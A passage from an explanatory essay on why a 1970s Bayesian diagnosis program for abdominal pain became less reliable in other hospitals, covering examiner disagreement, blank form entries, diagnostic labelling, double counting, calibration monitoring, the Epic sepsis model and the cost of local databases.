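Doctors can disagree about whether a patient has rebound tenderness, which is pain when the examiner's hand lets go. A patient may wince only slightly, or mention the pain only when asked. One doctor records the sign only if the patient visibly flinches, while another accepts a "yes". Guarding, a tightening of the abdominal muscles under the examiner's hand, is also hard to judge because nervous patients tense their muscles too, and the doctor has to decide whether the tightening is involuntary.

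In the invented Leeds figures, doctors recorded rebound tenderness in 70% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of those with non-specific pain. If doctors at a new hospital accept milder reactions, they might still record it in 70% of patients with appendicitis but in 45% of those with non-specific pain. The likelihood ratio would then fall from 3.5 to 1.6 (70 ÷ 45). With the same starting odds and the same second finding, the correct odds would be 3.5, but the program would still give 8.0 because it uses the Leeds figures.

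| Patient who has the second finding | Program prints | Correct probability of appendicitis |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound tenderness recorded | 89% | 78% |
| Rebound tenderness not recorded | 46% | 55% |

For the patient without the sign, the program ranks non-specific pain first although appendicitis is more likely. When doctors record the sign this freely, its absence would be stronger evidence against appendicitis than the program's figures suggest only if they also recorded it more often in appendicitis, and in this example they don't. A looser standard would probably raise somewhat the share of appendicitis patients recorded as having the sign. If that share rose to 80%, the correct probability of appendicitis for the patient with the sign would also be 80%, still well below the printed 89%.

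One altered finding has a limited effect on the result, but the program multiplies the ratios for many findings together, so the errors compound. If a patient had three independent signs, each with a ratio of 3.5 in Leeds and 1.6 in the new hospital, the program would print 96% when the correct figure was 68%.

Doctors can also record a sign less often than doctors in Leeds did, because they have a stricter standard or less practice in finding it. Suppose they record rebound tenderness in 45% of appendicitis patients and 10% of those with non-specific pain. The sign would then be missing from the forms of 55 in every 100 appendicitis patients, compared with 30 in Leeds. For a patient with only the second finding, the program would again print 46%, but the correct figure would be 58%.

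Recording too many signs therefore tends to cause false alarms, and recording too few tends to cause missed cases. The program raised many false alarms in Akershus. In the British and German studies it raised few but missed many cases, which is what under-recording would produce.

Patients who arrived early, before the signs had developed, would produce the same pattern. A doctor would record "no rebound tenderness" whether the sign was absent or the doctor had missed it, so researchers cannot use the program's errors to distinguish the two explanations. Distinguishing them would require doctors from both hospitals to examine the same patients.

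### How far doctors disagree about one patient

In *Observer Variation in Clinical Diagnosis*, Gill, Leaper and colleagues (1973) from the Leeds team first surveyed how differently they themselves recorded the history and examination of patients with abdominal pain. Their disagreement was as bad as earlier research on other kinds of patients had led them to expect. They then wrote a set of agreed definitions, and their disagreement fell quickly and considerably.

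They also estimated that faulty data could account for a wrong computer diagnosis in at most 4.7% of 552 patients, or about 26 people. The team concluded that mistakes in collecting data need not be the main cause of wrong diagnoses.

That conclusion is less reassuring than it looks, since the 4.7% is low largely because the program made so few errors of any kind in that unit. The 552 patients appear to be the same series in which the program was right 91.5% of the time. If so, it was wrong in about 47 cases, and faulty data could have caused up to 26 of those errors, more than half. The doctors whose agreement improved had also written the definitions themselves, while a house surgeon in another town would know them only from a printed form.

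In *The Reliability of Medical History and Physical Examination*, Bjerregaard, Brynitz and colleagues (1983) ran a more demanding test in Denmark. Four clinicians examined each of 40 randomly chosen patients. Each clinician filled in a special form and wrote down a tentative diagnosis.

The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

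Suppose two doctors each record guarding in 30% of patients and agree on 80% of patients. If they ticked boxes at random at that rate, they would agree on 58% (both present in 9%, both absent in 49%). Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, researchers call values between about 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate".

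The Danish clinicians disagreed more about symptoms than about diagnoses. An automatic diagnosis system was less accurate than the clinicians and less precise, probably meaning that it gave less consistent answers for the same patient. The researchers suggested that this might explain why computers had been of limited value in diagnosis.

Their result is the best direct evidence for the explanation proposed here for Whipps Cross. Four doctors can describe a patient differently and still reach the same diagnosis, perhaps because each knows what their own words mean, or because they notice things the form has no box for. A program that receives only the words has no access to either kind of information. The study included only 40 patients from one country, so it cannot show how much accuracy a program would lose elsewhere for this reason.

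Later studies suggest that doctors continued to disagree about examination findings. In *The interrater variation of ED abdominal examination findings*, senior and trainee emergency doctors agreed almost perfectly on whether a patient had an abdominal mass, but only moderately on guarding, distension and tenderness. In *Interexaminer reliability in physical examination of pediatric patients with abdominal pain*, which covered 68 children and teenagers, agreement between trainees and senior doctors was less than moderate for the components of the examination, including guarding and rebound tenderness. Agreement may have been lower in this study partly because children are harder to examine.

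Doctors are not always consistent with themselves either. Durup-Dickenson, Christensen and Gade (2013), in *Abdominal auscultation does not provide clear clinical diagnoses*, played recordings of bowel sounds to 100 doctors and included eight of the recordings twice. When a doctor heard the same recording again, the two judgments matched only about half the time. Since the patient's sounds and the use of the stethoscope were the same in both playings, the variation came from the doctor.

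Two interviewers can record different answers from the same patient, even to factual questions such as whether the patient has vomited or when the pain started. *Inter-rater reliability of historical data collected by non-medical research assistants and physicians* compared the answers that 65 patients gave to a research assistant and to a trainee doctor, who both used standard forms with the same questions. Across 43 items, the median kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.59. A quarter of the items had a kappa of 0.37 or lower.

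### Random disagreement and local habits

The Leeds table came from forms that Leeds doctors had filled in, so it already reflected their mistakes. Disagreement among doctors within a hospital therefore does not by itself explain why accuracy should fall in another one. Accuracy falls in a new hospital if its doctors make more mistakes than the Leeds doctors did, or if they share a different way of describing or recording findings.

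The worked example shows that a shared habit can do more harm. Suppose the new doctors follow the Leeds definition of rebound tenderness but record the sign wrongly, at random, in an extra 10% of patients. They will then record it in 66% of appendicitis patients and 26% of those with non-specific pain:

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.66

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.26

The likelihood ratio falls to 2.5, and the correct answer for the patient with both findings is 85%. If the doctors were wrong about one patient in five, the correct answer would be 82%. The looser definition lowered it to 78%, although the doctors who used that definition might have agreed with one another perfectly. A hospital that measured only its doctors' agreement would therefore miss the effect of the looser definition, which was the larger problem.

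The time of the examination also affects the record. Rebound tenderness may be absent at noon and present by evening. The 1971 findings dated from when a registrar first saw the patient on the ward, and the 1986 findings from when the first hospital doctor did, so the same patient could have had different findings at those two points.

These studies show that hospitals could plausibly have differed enough in how they recorded findings to matter. They do not measure the difference, because none compared how often doctors in Leeds and at another hospital recorded each finding in the same patients.

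### Blank entries

A form can also have blanks. An empty box for rebound tenderness may mean that the doctor looked for the sign and didn't find it, or that the doctor never looked. Naive Bayes can handle a finding that nobody checked by leaving it out of the multiplication, but the record has to distinguish unchecked findings from absent ones.

| Rebound tenderness in a patient with the second finding | Factor | Probability of appendicitis |
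|---|---|---|
| Present | 3.5 | 89% |
| Not checked | 1 | 70% |
| Checked and absent | 0.375 | 46% |

How blanks in a patient's record are entered determines which disease the program lists first. If a research assistant enters every blank as "absent", patients who were examined hastily will look less ill than they are, and the program will miss more cases of appendicitis.

The correct probability also depends on how often a hospital's doctors check for the sign. If they check only 80% of patients, chosen regardless of how ill they look, and everyone treats a blank as "absent", the recorded frequencies become 56% in appendicitis and 16% in non-specific pain. A recorded sign still has a ratio of 3.5, but the ratio for an unrecorded one is now 44 ÷ 84, or 0.52, because some patients without an entry have the sign. The correct probability for a patient without an entry is 54%, but a program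 built where doctors checked everybody would print 46%.

Doctors do not skip examinations at random. They may leave out an uncomfortable test when a patient looks well, so a blank on the form at the hospital where the program was developed can be evidence that the illness is mild. A blank would not be evidence of this in a hospital where doctors mostly left blanks because the emergency department was crowded. A program that had learned from the first hospital's blanks would then make errors in the second, even if every entry on the second hospital's forms was accurate.

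### How hospitals assign the final diagnosis

Doctors also record the final diagnosis, and some diagnoses are much more certain than others. For appendicitis, Liu and colleagues describe the standard as examination of the removed appendix under a microscope. Surgeons cannot ethically remove an appendix just to prove it is healthy, so for patients who do not have the operation, the standard is the hospital's final diagnosis plus follow-up. The reviewers accepted studies that relied on a final diagnosis even if its criteria were unclear or not standardized, so the accuracy figures they collected do not all use the same standard.

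Non-specific abdominal pain is the least firm diagnosis because doctors use it when they find no specific cause. The number of patients who receive it therefore depends on how thoroughly doctors at each hospital investigate. Liu and colleagues cite a one-year follow-up in which two-thirds of patients with this label never received a firm diagnosis and the rest turned out to have minor conditions.

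In the 1971 results, the program was right in 136 of the 149 patients with non-specific pain. If a hospital that investigated further had diagnosed a minor condition in a third of them, none of those conditions would have been on the program's list, and about 45 correct answers would have become errors. Overall accuracy would have dropped from 91.8% to about 77%, even though the patients and printouts were the same. This is close to the worst case, because a year of follow-up reveals conditions that no hospital would identify before discharge.

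A milder version of this difficulty occurred with urinary problems. The Leeds team counted urinary infections as non-specific pain. Counting all urinary problems that way would raise the share of the British emergency department patients with non-specific pain from 53.7% to 59.2%.

A program's measured accuracy also depends on how readily surgeons operate, because some mild appendicitis probably settles without an operation. Suppose 100 patients have an inflamed appendix, and the program correctly identifies 90 of them. A hospital that operates on all 100 will confirm appendicitis in every case and score the program at 90%. Another hospital waits a day, and 20 of the patients recover and go home with a diagnosis of non-specific pain. If the program does equally well with the patients who recover and those who have surgery, it is right about 72 of the 80 who have surgery. The two recovered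 patients whose appendicitis it missed also count as correct, so its score is 74%.

A five-year study in Copenhagen gives some idea of how often doctors give the label "nonspecific abdominal pain" to patients with appendicitis. Jess, Bjerregaard and colleagues (1982), in *Prognosis of acute nonspecific abdominal pain*, followed 230 patients who had left hospital with that diagnosis. Of the 198 survivors they could trace, 77% stayed free of symptoms. Fourteen returned to hospital with acute pain, and five of those had appendicitis. Serious missed disease was therefore uncommon in that hospital. The study could not count patients whose appendicitis had settled for good, since they would have stayed well like patients who never had it.

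The 1986 trial used agreed criteria and double checking, so labelling is unlikely to explain most of the fall to about 70%. But Adams and colleagues followed patients only until discharge or death, while the Leeds team in 1971 had reviewed patients who settled and went home. At the three large centres with a computer in the emergency department, 74% of the patients with non-specific pain were never admitted. If one of them had early appendicitis and went to another hospital the next day, the trial could have counted a correct computer diagnosis as an error.

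The evidence also depended on which records each hospital kept. Brighton contributed no figures from before the computer arrived because it lacked the microscope reports needed to confirm the diagnoses.

### A sepsis model in present-day hospitals

Many hospital programs now take their data from electronic records instead of a special form, but they can still depend on how each hospital records information. One example is a widely used American model for sepsis, which is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with record-keeping software, released the model in 2018. It gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100.

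Researchers usually judge such a model by the area under the curve, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. In 2021 a University of Michigan team published a test on 38,455 hospital stays and found a score of 0.63. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, or 1,709 people.

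Much of the disagreement was about what counted as a case of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the testers, who explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, although "people bill differently across services and hospitals". Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted on it. Singh's team used a definition closer to those of two federal agencies. Singh thought Epic's definition was the wrong one for patients and hospitals, but he did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

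Later tests partly fit this account, but the definition cannot be the whole explanation. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2023 study that used diagnosis codes and found 0.83, at the top of Epic's own range. However, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results from nine hospitals in a single study that still ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

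The model had a related weakness because its inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the order reflects the doctor's judgment as well as the patient's condition. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, the computer scientist Jenna Wiens suspected that some of the model's data encoded clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues report that in this later Michigan study, the area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance, when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began.

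Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reported that the company had changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. Hospitals can also train this version on their own records. A 2025 study in one hospital's emergency department found an area under the curve of 0.90 for the second version, compared with 0.77 for the original.

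*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, covering 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version of the model beat the old one in all four, with areas under the curve from 0.82 to 0.92. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to act on scores of 14 or more, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta on scores of 37 or more. Wong and colleagues attribute part of the variation between health systems to differences between patients, so the variation does not measure the effect of recording alone.

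Missing entries had a clearer effect. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. The number of patients affected depends partly on how quickly a hospital draws blood and runs the test. The researchers had to exclude 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan from the published accuracy figures because these patients met the criteria for sepsis before the model had produced a usable score.

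Dutta and colleagues isolated the effect of the definition in a way the abdominal pain studies never did. They ran the second version silently in the hospitals of one Massachusetts health system and compared the same scores from 198,494 visits with each of three standard definitions. The last column uses a cut-off chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms.

| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Cases | Area under the curve | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
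|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The number of cases among the same patients more than doubles from one definition to another. The model was trained using the Sepsis-3 definition but ranked patients most accurately under SEP-1. A smaller share of its warnings were right under SEP-1, though, partly because that definition counts so few cases.

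The second version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than the first. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, the area under the curve for Sepsis-3 did not fall. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactic acid test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

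The definition still relies on what doctors do. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as a Sepsis-3 case only if they had a culture of blood or another body fluid and received at least two doses of antibiotics. If a patient had sepsis but nobody treated them for an infection, the researchers would have counted them as not having it and scored any warning from the model as a false alarm.

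## Why the program gave no sign that it had become less reliable

A new hospital could differ from Leeds both in its patients and in how its doctors recorded what they found. The worked example shows how large the error can become when both differ.

The program gives the patient with rebound tenderness and the second finding an 89% probability of appendicitis. Suppose this patient comes through an emergency department where appendicitis is rarer, so the starting odds are 0.35. Suppose the doctors there also accept milder reactions as rebound tenderness, so its likelihood ratio is 1.6 instead of 3.5. The correct odds are then:

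0.35 × 1.6 × 4 = 2.2

The probability of appendicitis is 69%, but the program still prints 89% because its stored figures are the same and the doctor has ticked the same boxes. Among 100 such patients, 31 would not have appendicitis, although a doctor relying on the printouts would expect only 11.

For a patient with the second finding but no rebound tenderness, the two changes nearly cancel out. The correct probability is 43%, and the program prints 46%. A doctor who checked the program on a few patients like this would find nothing wrong.

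### Why the probabilities always add up to 100%

The program divided each disease's score by the total of all seven scores, so the printed probabilities always added up to 100%. They would do so in any hospital, and even if someone had filled the program's table with random numbers. The total is therefore no evidence that the probabilities are accurate for the patient.

Dividing the scores by their total also removes useful information. That total is the probability, according to the program's figures, that a patient would have this exact set of findings, and it is very small when the listed diseases hardly ever produce such a combination.

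For example, suppose the second finding occurs in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 15% of those with non-specific pain. Suppose the form also has a box for a pulsating swelling, which can mean that the body's main artery has ballooned and may burst. Doctors have recorded this swelling in one in 1,000 patients in each group.

| Findings | Score for appendicitis | Score for non-specific pain | Total | Printed probability of appendicitis |
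|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebound tenderness and second finding | 0.153 | 0.019 | 0.172 | 89% |
| The same, with a pulsating swelling | 0.000153 | 0.000019 | 0.000172 | 89% |

A surgeon would notice the swelling before anything else on the form, but it doesn't change the printed percentage because it makes both scores a thousand times smaller.

### Patients whose disease was not on the list

In the 1971 trial, eight patients had diseases that were not on the program's list. These included bleeding ovarian cysts, a perforated bowel cancer and a ruptured blood clot around the spleen, all of which needed urgent surgery. The program could only divide a total probability of 100% among the seven diseases on its list, so every diagnosis it offered for these patients was wrong.

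The program's answers for these eight patients were probably less dangerous than they might have been. It put non-specific pain first for 137 patients in the trial, and 136 of them had it, so it can have given that label to at most one of the eight. It named a specific disease for the others, which would at least have kept a surgeon's attention on them, but their printouts looked like any other patient's.

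The program produced no diagnosis for the two patients whose findings the clinicians could not agree on, and the Leeds team said that it had "failed safe". This safeguard worked only if at least two people examined the patient and noticed that they disagreed. It could not help when a junior doctor filled in the form alone, or when all the doctors in a hospital shared a definition that differed from the one used in Leeds.

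Otherwise the team relied on the doctor's judgment. Users needed to understand only that the computer could be wrong and that its probabilities depended on the data they gave it. This was good advice, but it applied equally to every printout, so it could not help a doctor decide which ones to distrust.

### How double counting hid doubtful cases

A doctor might reasonably treat a low probability, such as 50% for the program's first choice, as a warning that the case is doubtful. Double counting made this warning less dependable because it pushed the printed probabilities towards 0% and 100%.

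Suppose the form also asks about pain on coughing. Of patients with rebound tenderness, 84% have this pain, compared with 4% of those without, whichever disease they have. Once the doctor knows about the rebound tenderness, the cough therefore adds no information about the disease. But the program stores its frequency in each disease separately:

0.70 × 0.84 + 0.30 × 0.04 = 0.60 in appendicitis

0.20 × 0.84 + 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.20 in non-specific pain

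This gives pain on coughing a likelihood ratio of 3. When the patient with both original findings also has pain on coughing, the program multiplies odds of 8.0 by 3 and prints 96%. The correct figure in Leeds is still 89%. If pain on coughing adds no information in the new hospital either, the correct figure there is still 69%.

Absent findings have the opposite effect. A patient with the second finding but neither rebound tenderness nor pain on coughing should have a probability of 46% in Leeds, but the program prints 30%, which makes an almost evenly balanced case look fairly clear.

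Overconfidence could be a practical problem. In the extended liver unit series, only 77% of the King's College Hospital jaundice program's "certain" diagnoses (those with a probability above 96%) were right. Double counting may be only part of the reason, since some patients had diseases that were not on the program's list.

Double counting helps explain why the Leeds program could still print high probabilities after it had become less accurate elsewhere. It does not explain the loss of accuracy, because it affected the printouts in Leeds too.

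### Checking for unusual findings

The program could have warned doctors about some patients without needing any new data. It already added up each patient's scores, so it could have compared that total with those of earlier patients and flagged, for example, the lowest 1%. This would have picked out the patient with the pulsating swelling.

Researchers in the field knew that unusual patients were a problem. Jørgen Hilden and Beth Bjerregaard published *Computer-aided diagnosis and the atypical case* in 1976, in a conference volume that de Dombal co-edited. The same volume included the report of the Leeds program's test in Copenhagen.

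A check based on the total would have relied on the program's assumption that findings are independent. In the example, 59% of appendicitis patients have both rebound tenderness and pain on coughing, but multiplying the two frequencies gives only 42%, so the program would underestimate how common this combination is. With thirty findings, many of them related, some typical patients could seem very unusual. Comparing totals with those of real earlier patients would partly correct for this, because their totals would also be too low.

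The larger weakness is that the meaning of a word can change without making any patient look unusual. If doctors record rebound tenderness more freely, each form still contains an ordinary combination of findings, and the change shows up only in counts across many forms. In the two-disease example, 38% of the forms in Leeds record rebound tenderness, compared with 52% in the emergency department with the looser definition.

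A hospital could make this count without knowing any final diagnoses, but it could not tell from the result whether the printed probability was too high or too low. Rebound tenderness would also appear on 52% of the forms if doctors used the Leeds definition and 63% of the patients had appendicitis. The correct probability for the patient with both findings would then be 96%, so the printed 89% would be too low. With the looser definition, the correct probability is 69%, so the printed figure is much too high.

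Counting the second finding would help the hospital tell these two causes apart. It would appear on 43% of forms if appendicitis had become that common, but on only 27% if the looser definition were the cause. The comparison works only if the hospital's doctors record the second finding as Leeds doctors did, which the hospital would also have to check.

### Comparing printouts with final diagnoses

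The surest check was to wait for the final diagnoses and compare the program's stated probabilities with how often its diagnoses proved correct. Hilden, Habbema and Bjerregaard (1978) described how to do this in *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis*. Their methods estimate how far a program departs from perfect calibration, which they called "reliability", and test whether the departure could be due to chance.

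They looked in particular for overconfidence, which double counting produces, and for "size bias", a tendency to diagnose common diseases too often. Having too few patients with a rare disease in the database can cause size bias. Suppose 10% of patients with a rare disease have a certain symptom, but the database contains only eight people with the disease. There is a 43% chance that none of the eight has the symptom. If none does, and the program's builders don't adjust for the small sample, the program stores a frequency of zero and rules out the disease in every future patient who has the symptom.

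Hilden and colleagues used Copenhagen data on acute abdominal pain, from the same branch of medicine as the Leeds program, to illustrate their methods for detecting an unnoticed loss of accuracy. In the first paper of the series, they noted that researchers had put much more effort into building such programs than into evaluating them. They thought the usual error rates gave a crude picture of only one aspect of performance. They proposed tables that separate confident diagnoses from doubtful ones, and another that shows which diseases a program has rated as improbable.

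In another paper, Hilden and colleagues distinguished reliability from discriminatory ability and from sharpness. Discriminatory ability is how well the probabilities separate patients with different diseases. Sharpness is how close the probabilities are to 0% or 100%, whether or not they are right. Only sharpness can be seen from the printouts alone, and double counting increases it without making the program better at telling diseases apart.

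The same paper discusses scoring rules, which penalize a program according to the probabilities it gave. One common rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. If 69% of a group have appendicitis, a program that gives them all 89% has an average penalty of 0.25. A program that gives them all 69% has a penalty of 0.21, the lowest possible. Hilden and colleagues argued for "proper" rules such as this one, which reward a program for stating the true probability. The two programs would score the same on a count of correct first choices, because both put appendicitis first for everyone.

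A hospital could detect a large error of this kind fairly quickly. If 50 patients receive a printed probability of 89%, about 44 should have appendicitis. If the correct figure is 69%, only about 34 will, and chance would seldom produce such a gap. In the 1971 trial the program ranked appendicitis first for 93 patients in eleven months, so a similar unit would collect 50 in about six months. Smaller errors take much longer to find. If the correct figure is 83%, the hospital would need about 240 patients, or more than two years of printouts, to have an 80% chance of detecting the error.

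This check would reveal the effects of both different patients and different words, though it would not show which was responsible. It required following up every patient, including those who went home. The 1986 trial did this on a large scale, but few hospitals would have done so without a research project to pay for it.

### Can current models be checked before the outcomes are known?

Hospitals still have difficulty getting final outcomes in time. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) divides monitoring into two tasks: detecting that the data have changed and detecting that the model has become less accurate. The second task requires true outcomes, which are often late, expensive or missing. Several research groups have tried to detect lower accuracy from the patients' data and the model's own predictions instead.

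Computers can now detect changes in the data quite well. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. Their check compares the model's outputs for two groups of patients, without knowing which patients died. It detected differences between teaching and community hospitals, and changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. The model then became worse at ranking patients with respiratory disease by risk, and its area under the curve for them fell by 0.12.

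The check did not detect every change. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a blood test for heart damage, the researchers found no shift in the data. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* notes that a large change in the data may do no harm. It cites work showing that a model's calibration can get worse if someone corrects for the wrong kind of change. The hospital with rebound tenderness on 52% of its forms would run the same risk.

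*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a method meant to raise an alarm only when a change is harmful. D3M creates many slightly different versions of a model that should all fit the original patients about equally well. If these versions disagree more about new patients than about the original ones, the original data did not determine how to classify such patients, and the model's answers for them are doubtful.

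They tested D3M partly on heart disease records that Janosi, Detrano and others had gathered from several hospitals in the 1980s. The hospitals had different patients and collected data differently, and models become less accurate when moved between them. The table shows how often D3M and three other methods raised an alarm when each was set to allow about 10% false alarms.

| Method | 10 patients | 20 patients | 50 patients |
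|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Detectron, also based on disagreement | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Second model trained to tell old patients from new | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| Statistical comparison of the two groups (MMD-D) | 9% | 12% | 27% |

With ten patients, most of the methods detected the move little more often than they raised false alarms. The best method almost always detected it with 50 patients, but that method responds to any difference between the groups, including harmless ones. D3M's results varied widely between runs, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. In a separate test on hospital records from successive half-years, where accuracy barely changed, D3M raised few false alarms.

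Other methods try to estimate the model's accuracy. The simplest averages the model's confidence in its answers, since a well-calibrated model that is 90% confident on average should be right 90% of the time. This would have been circular for the Leeds program, because its printed probabilities were themselves in doubt. More complex methods first adjust the confidence using patients from the original hospital whose diagnoses are known.

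*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for estimating a model's accuracy without labelled cases, using three public collections of chest X-rays. When a model was tested on X-rays from the collection it was trained on, the estimates were wrong by less than one percentage point on average. When it was tested on another collection, they were wrong by about five. Even with an error of that size, a fall in accuracy from 92% to 70% would be easy to see.

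The methods did worse in simulations. The researchers added white bars mostly to the X-rays of patients with disease, so the model learned to rely on the bars. They then changed how often the bars appeared with disease. The estimates fell as the model's accuracy fell, but not far enough. When the researchers varied the share of patients with disease from 5% to 95%, every method had trouble. Moving the Leeds program to an emergency department would have caused a milder change of the same kind.

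A more basic limit of all these methods is that they may fail when the same findings come to mean something different. In *Confidence-based monitoring*, Kivimäki (2025) presents an estimator that outperformed the alternatives in more than 900 combinations of census data and models, but states that it may fail if the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes. The mathematical guarantee that Nguyen and colleagues give for an idealized version of D3M likewise assumes that this relation stays the same, but a looser definition of rebound tenderness changes it.

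Better statistics cannot remove this limit entirely. If two hospitals determine the final diagnosis differently, the program's measured accuracy can differ between them even when the forms and printouts are identical, and no calculation based only on the forms could reveal the difference.

Some practical signs may still give an early warning. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models in routine use at a large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered them. The table compares their results before use with those after the first six months. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, as they are with double counting.

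| Model's task | Area under the curve, before and after | Calibration slope, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a patient's deterioration | 0.82, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.71 |
| Predict sepsis | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.69 |
| Support diagnosis in outpatients | 0.84, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.85 |
| Predict poor outcomes from scans | 0.86, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.89 |

In the first two models, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while the ranking of patients had hardly changed. Staff who watched only the ranking would have noticed the problem late. Missing and delayed data increased before or during the loss of calibration, and were more closely linked to it than changes in the patients were. These are associations in four models at one organization, so they do not prove that missing data caused the loss of calibration.

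A hospital can count missing entries immediately, whereas the outcomes in Kopanitsa's study took from a day to eight weeks to arrive. Users of the Leeds program could have counted the blank boxes on their forms. That would have revealed hurried examinations, but not a doctor who filled in every box using a different definition.

Even when outcomes are known, they can mislead if doctors have acted on the predictions. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes how a correct warning can lead to treatment that prevents the predicted event, making the model appear wrong. This distortion grows as the model improves. One remedy is to withhold the predictions for some patients chosen at random. The Leeds team withheld them for every patient in 1971, but once doctors rely on a program, withholding its advice may put patients at risk.

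## Attempts to make programs work in new hospitals

A hospital where the Leeds program was unreliable could try to repair it by correcting the disease proportions, replacing the stored figures, or changing how its doctors examined patients and filled in the form. Many hospitals never attempted these repairs. Nolan, Brender and McNair (1991), in *Factors influencing the transferability of medical decision support systems*, wrote that such systems had tended to stay where their developers built them. From experiments in which countries exchanged databases and programs, they concluded that the main medical obstacles were epidemiology, terminology and methodology.

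The easiest repair is to correct for disease proportions, which requires only a count of final diagnoses. One year's count is enough for the common diseases. In the 1971 trial, 85 of 304 patients had appendicitis, which puts the true share between about 23% and 33%. But the correction doesn't change the program's figures for how often each finding occurs in each disease, and the proportions of the seven listed conditions were only a small part of the problem.

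Patients whose disease was not on the program's list were a bigger problem. Hasman reports that attempts to extend the list, for example to gynaecological disorders and dyspepsia, made the program perform worse. De Dombal concluded that such a system should keep to one area of medicine and, where possible, one clinical problem. Doctors therefore still had to judge which patients were suitable for the program.

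### The cost of a local database

A hospital could instead count how often each finding occurred among its own patients and replace the whole table. This corrects for differences in both patients and wording, so nobody has to work out which caused the errors.

Estimating how often a disease causes a particular symptom requires many patients. If half the people with the disease have the symptom, an estimate based on seven of them has a margin of error of about 37 percentage points. With 100 patients, the margin falls to about 10 points. The table shows how long the Leeds unit would have needed to see 100 patients with each condition at its 1971 rate.

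| Final diagnosis | Patients in 11 months | Time to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-specific abdominal pain | 149 | 7 months |
| Appendicitis | 85 | 13 months |
| Cholecystitis | 26 | 3.5 years |
| Small-bowel obstruction | 17 | 5.4 years |
| Pancreatitis | 8 | 11.5 years |
| Perforated peptic ulcer | 7 | 13 years |
| Diverticular disease | 4 | 23 years |

After 13 years the oldest records might no longer describe the hospital's current patients. A busy emergency department would collect cases faster. Whipps Cross saw 3,583 patients in about two years with the computer. If perforated ulcers were as common there as in the Leeds unit, it would have collected 100 in roughly two and a half years, but they were probably rarer because more of its patients had non-specific pain. Northallerton saw only 638 patients in the same period, so it would have needed about as long as the Leeds unit.

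Someone also had to chase the forms and follow up the patients. Some centres in the study by Adams and colleagues employed a project assistant, usually part-time, at an average of £3,000 a year. Adams and colleagues put the cost of a computer at £2,500, plus £500 a year for upkeep.

A hospital could collect fewer records by counting only the common conditions and borrowing figures for the rest. About a year of local records would be enough to cover appendicitis and non-specific pain. Many of the doctors' errors in 1971 came from confusing these two.

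Local figures also include local mistakes in diagnosis. If surgeons in a hospital often label mild appendicitis as non-specific pain, the new table will reflect that habit. The program's diagnoses will then match the surgeons' more often, which will raise its score without making the diagnoses any more correct.

### Did local figures improve accuracy?

The clearest test with abdominal pain was in Akershus, where using Norwegian data raised the program's overall accuracy. Nobody knows how much the data helped the program diagnose appendicitis.

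*Computer-aided diagnosis system for bone scintigrams from Japanese patients* (2012) measured the effect of local data more directly, though for a different kind of program. It compared two programs that look for cancer that has spread to the bones, one trained on 795 scans from European patients and the other on 904 from Japanese patients. The researchers ran both on scans from the same 257 Japanese patients and compared the results with the clinicians' final conclusions.

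| Measure | European training data | Japanese training data |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83% | 90% |
| Specificity | 57% | 81% |
| Overall accuracy | 61% | 82% |

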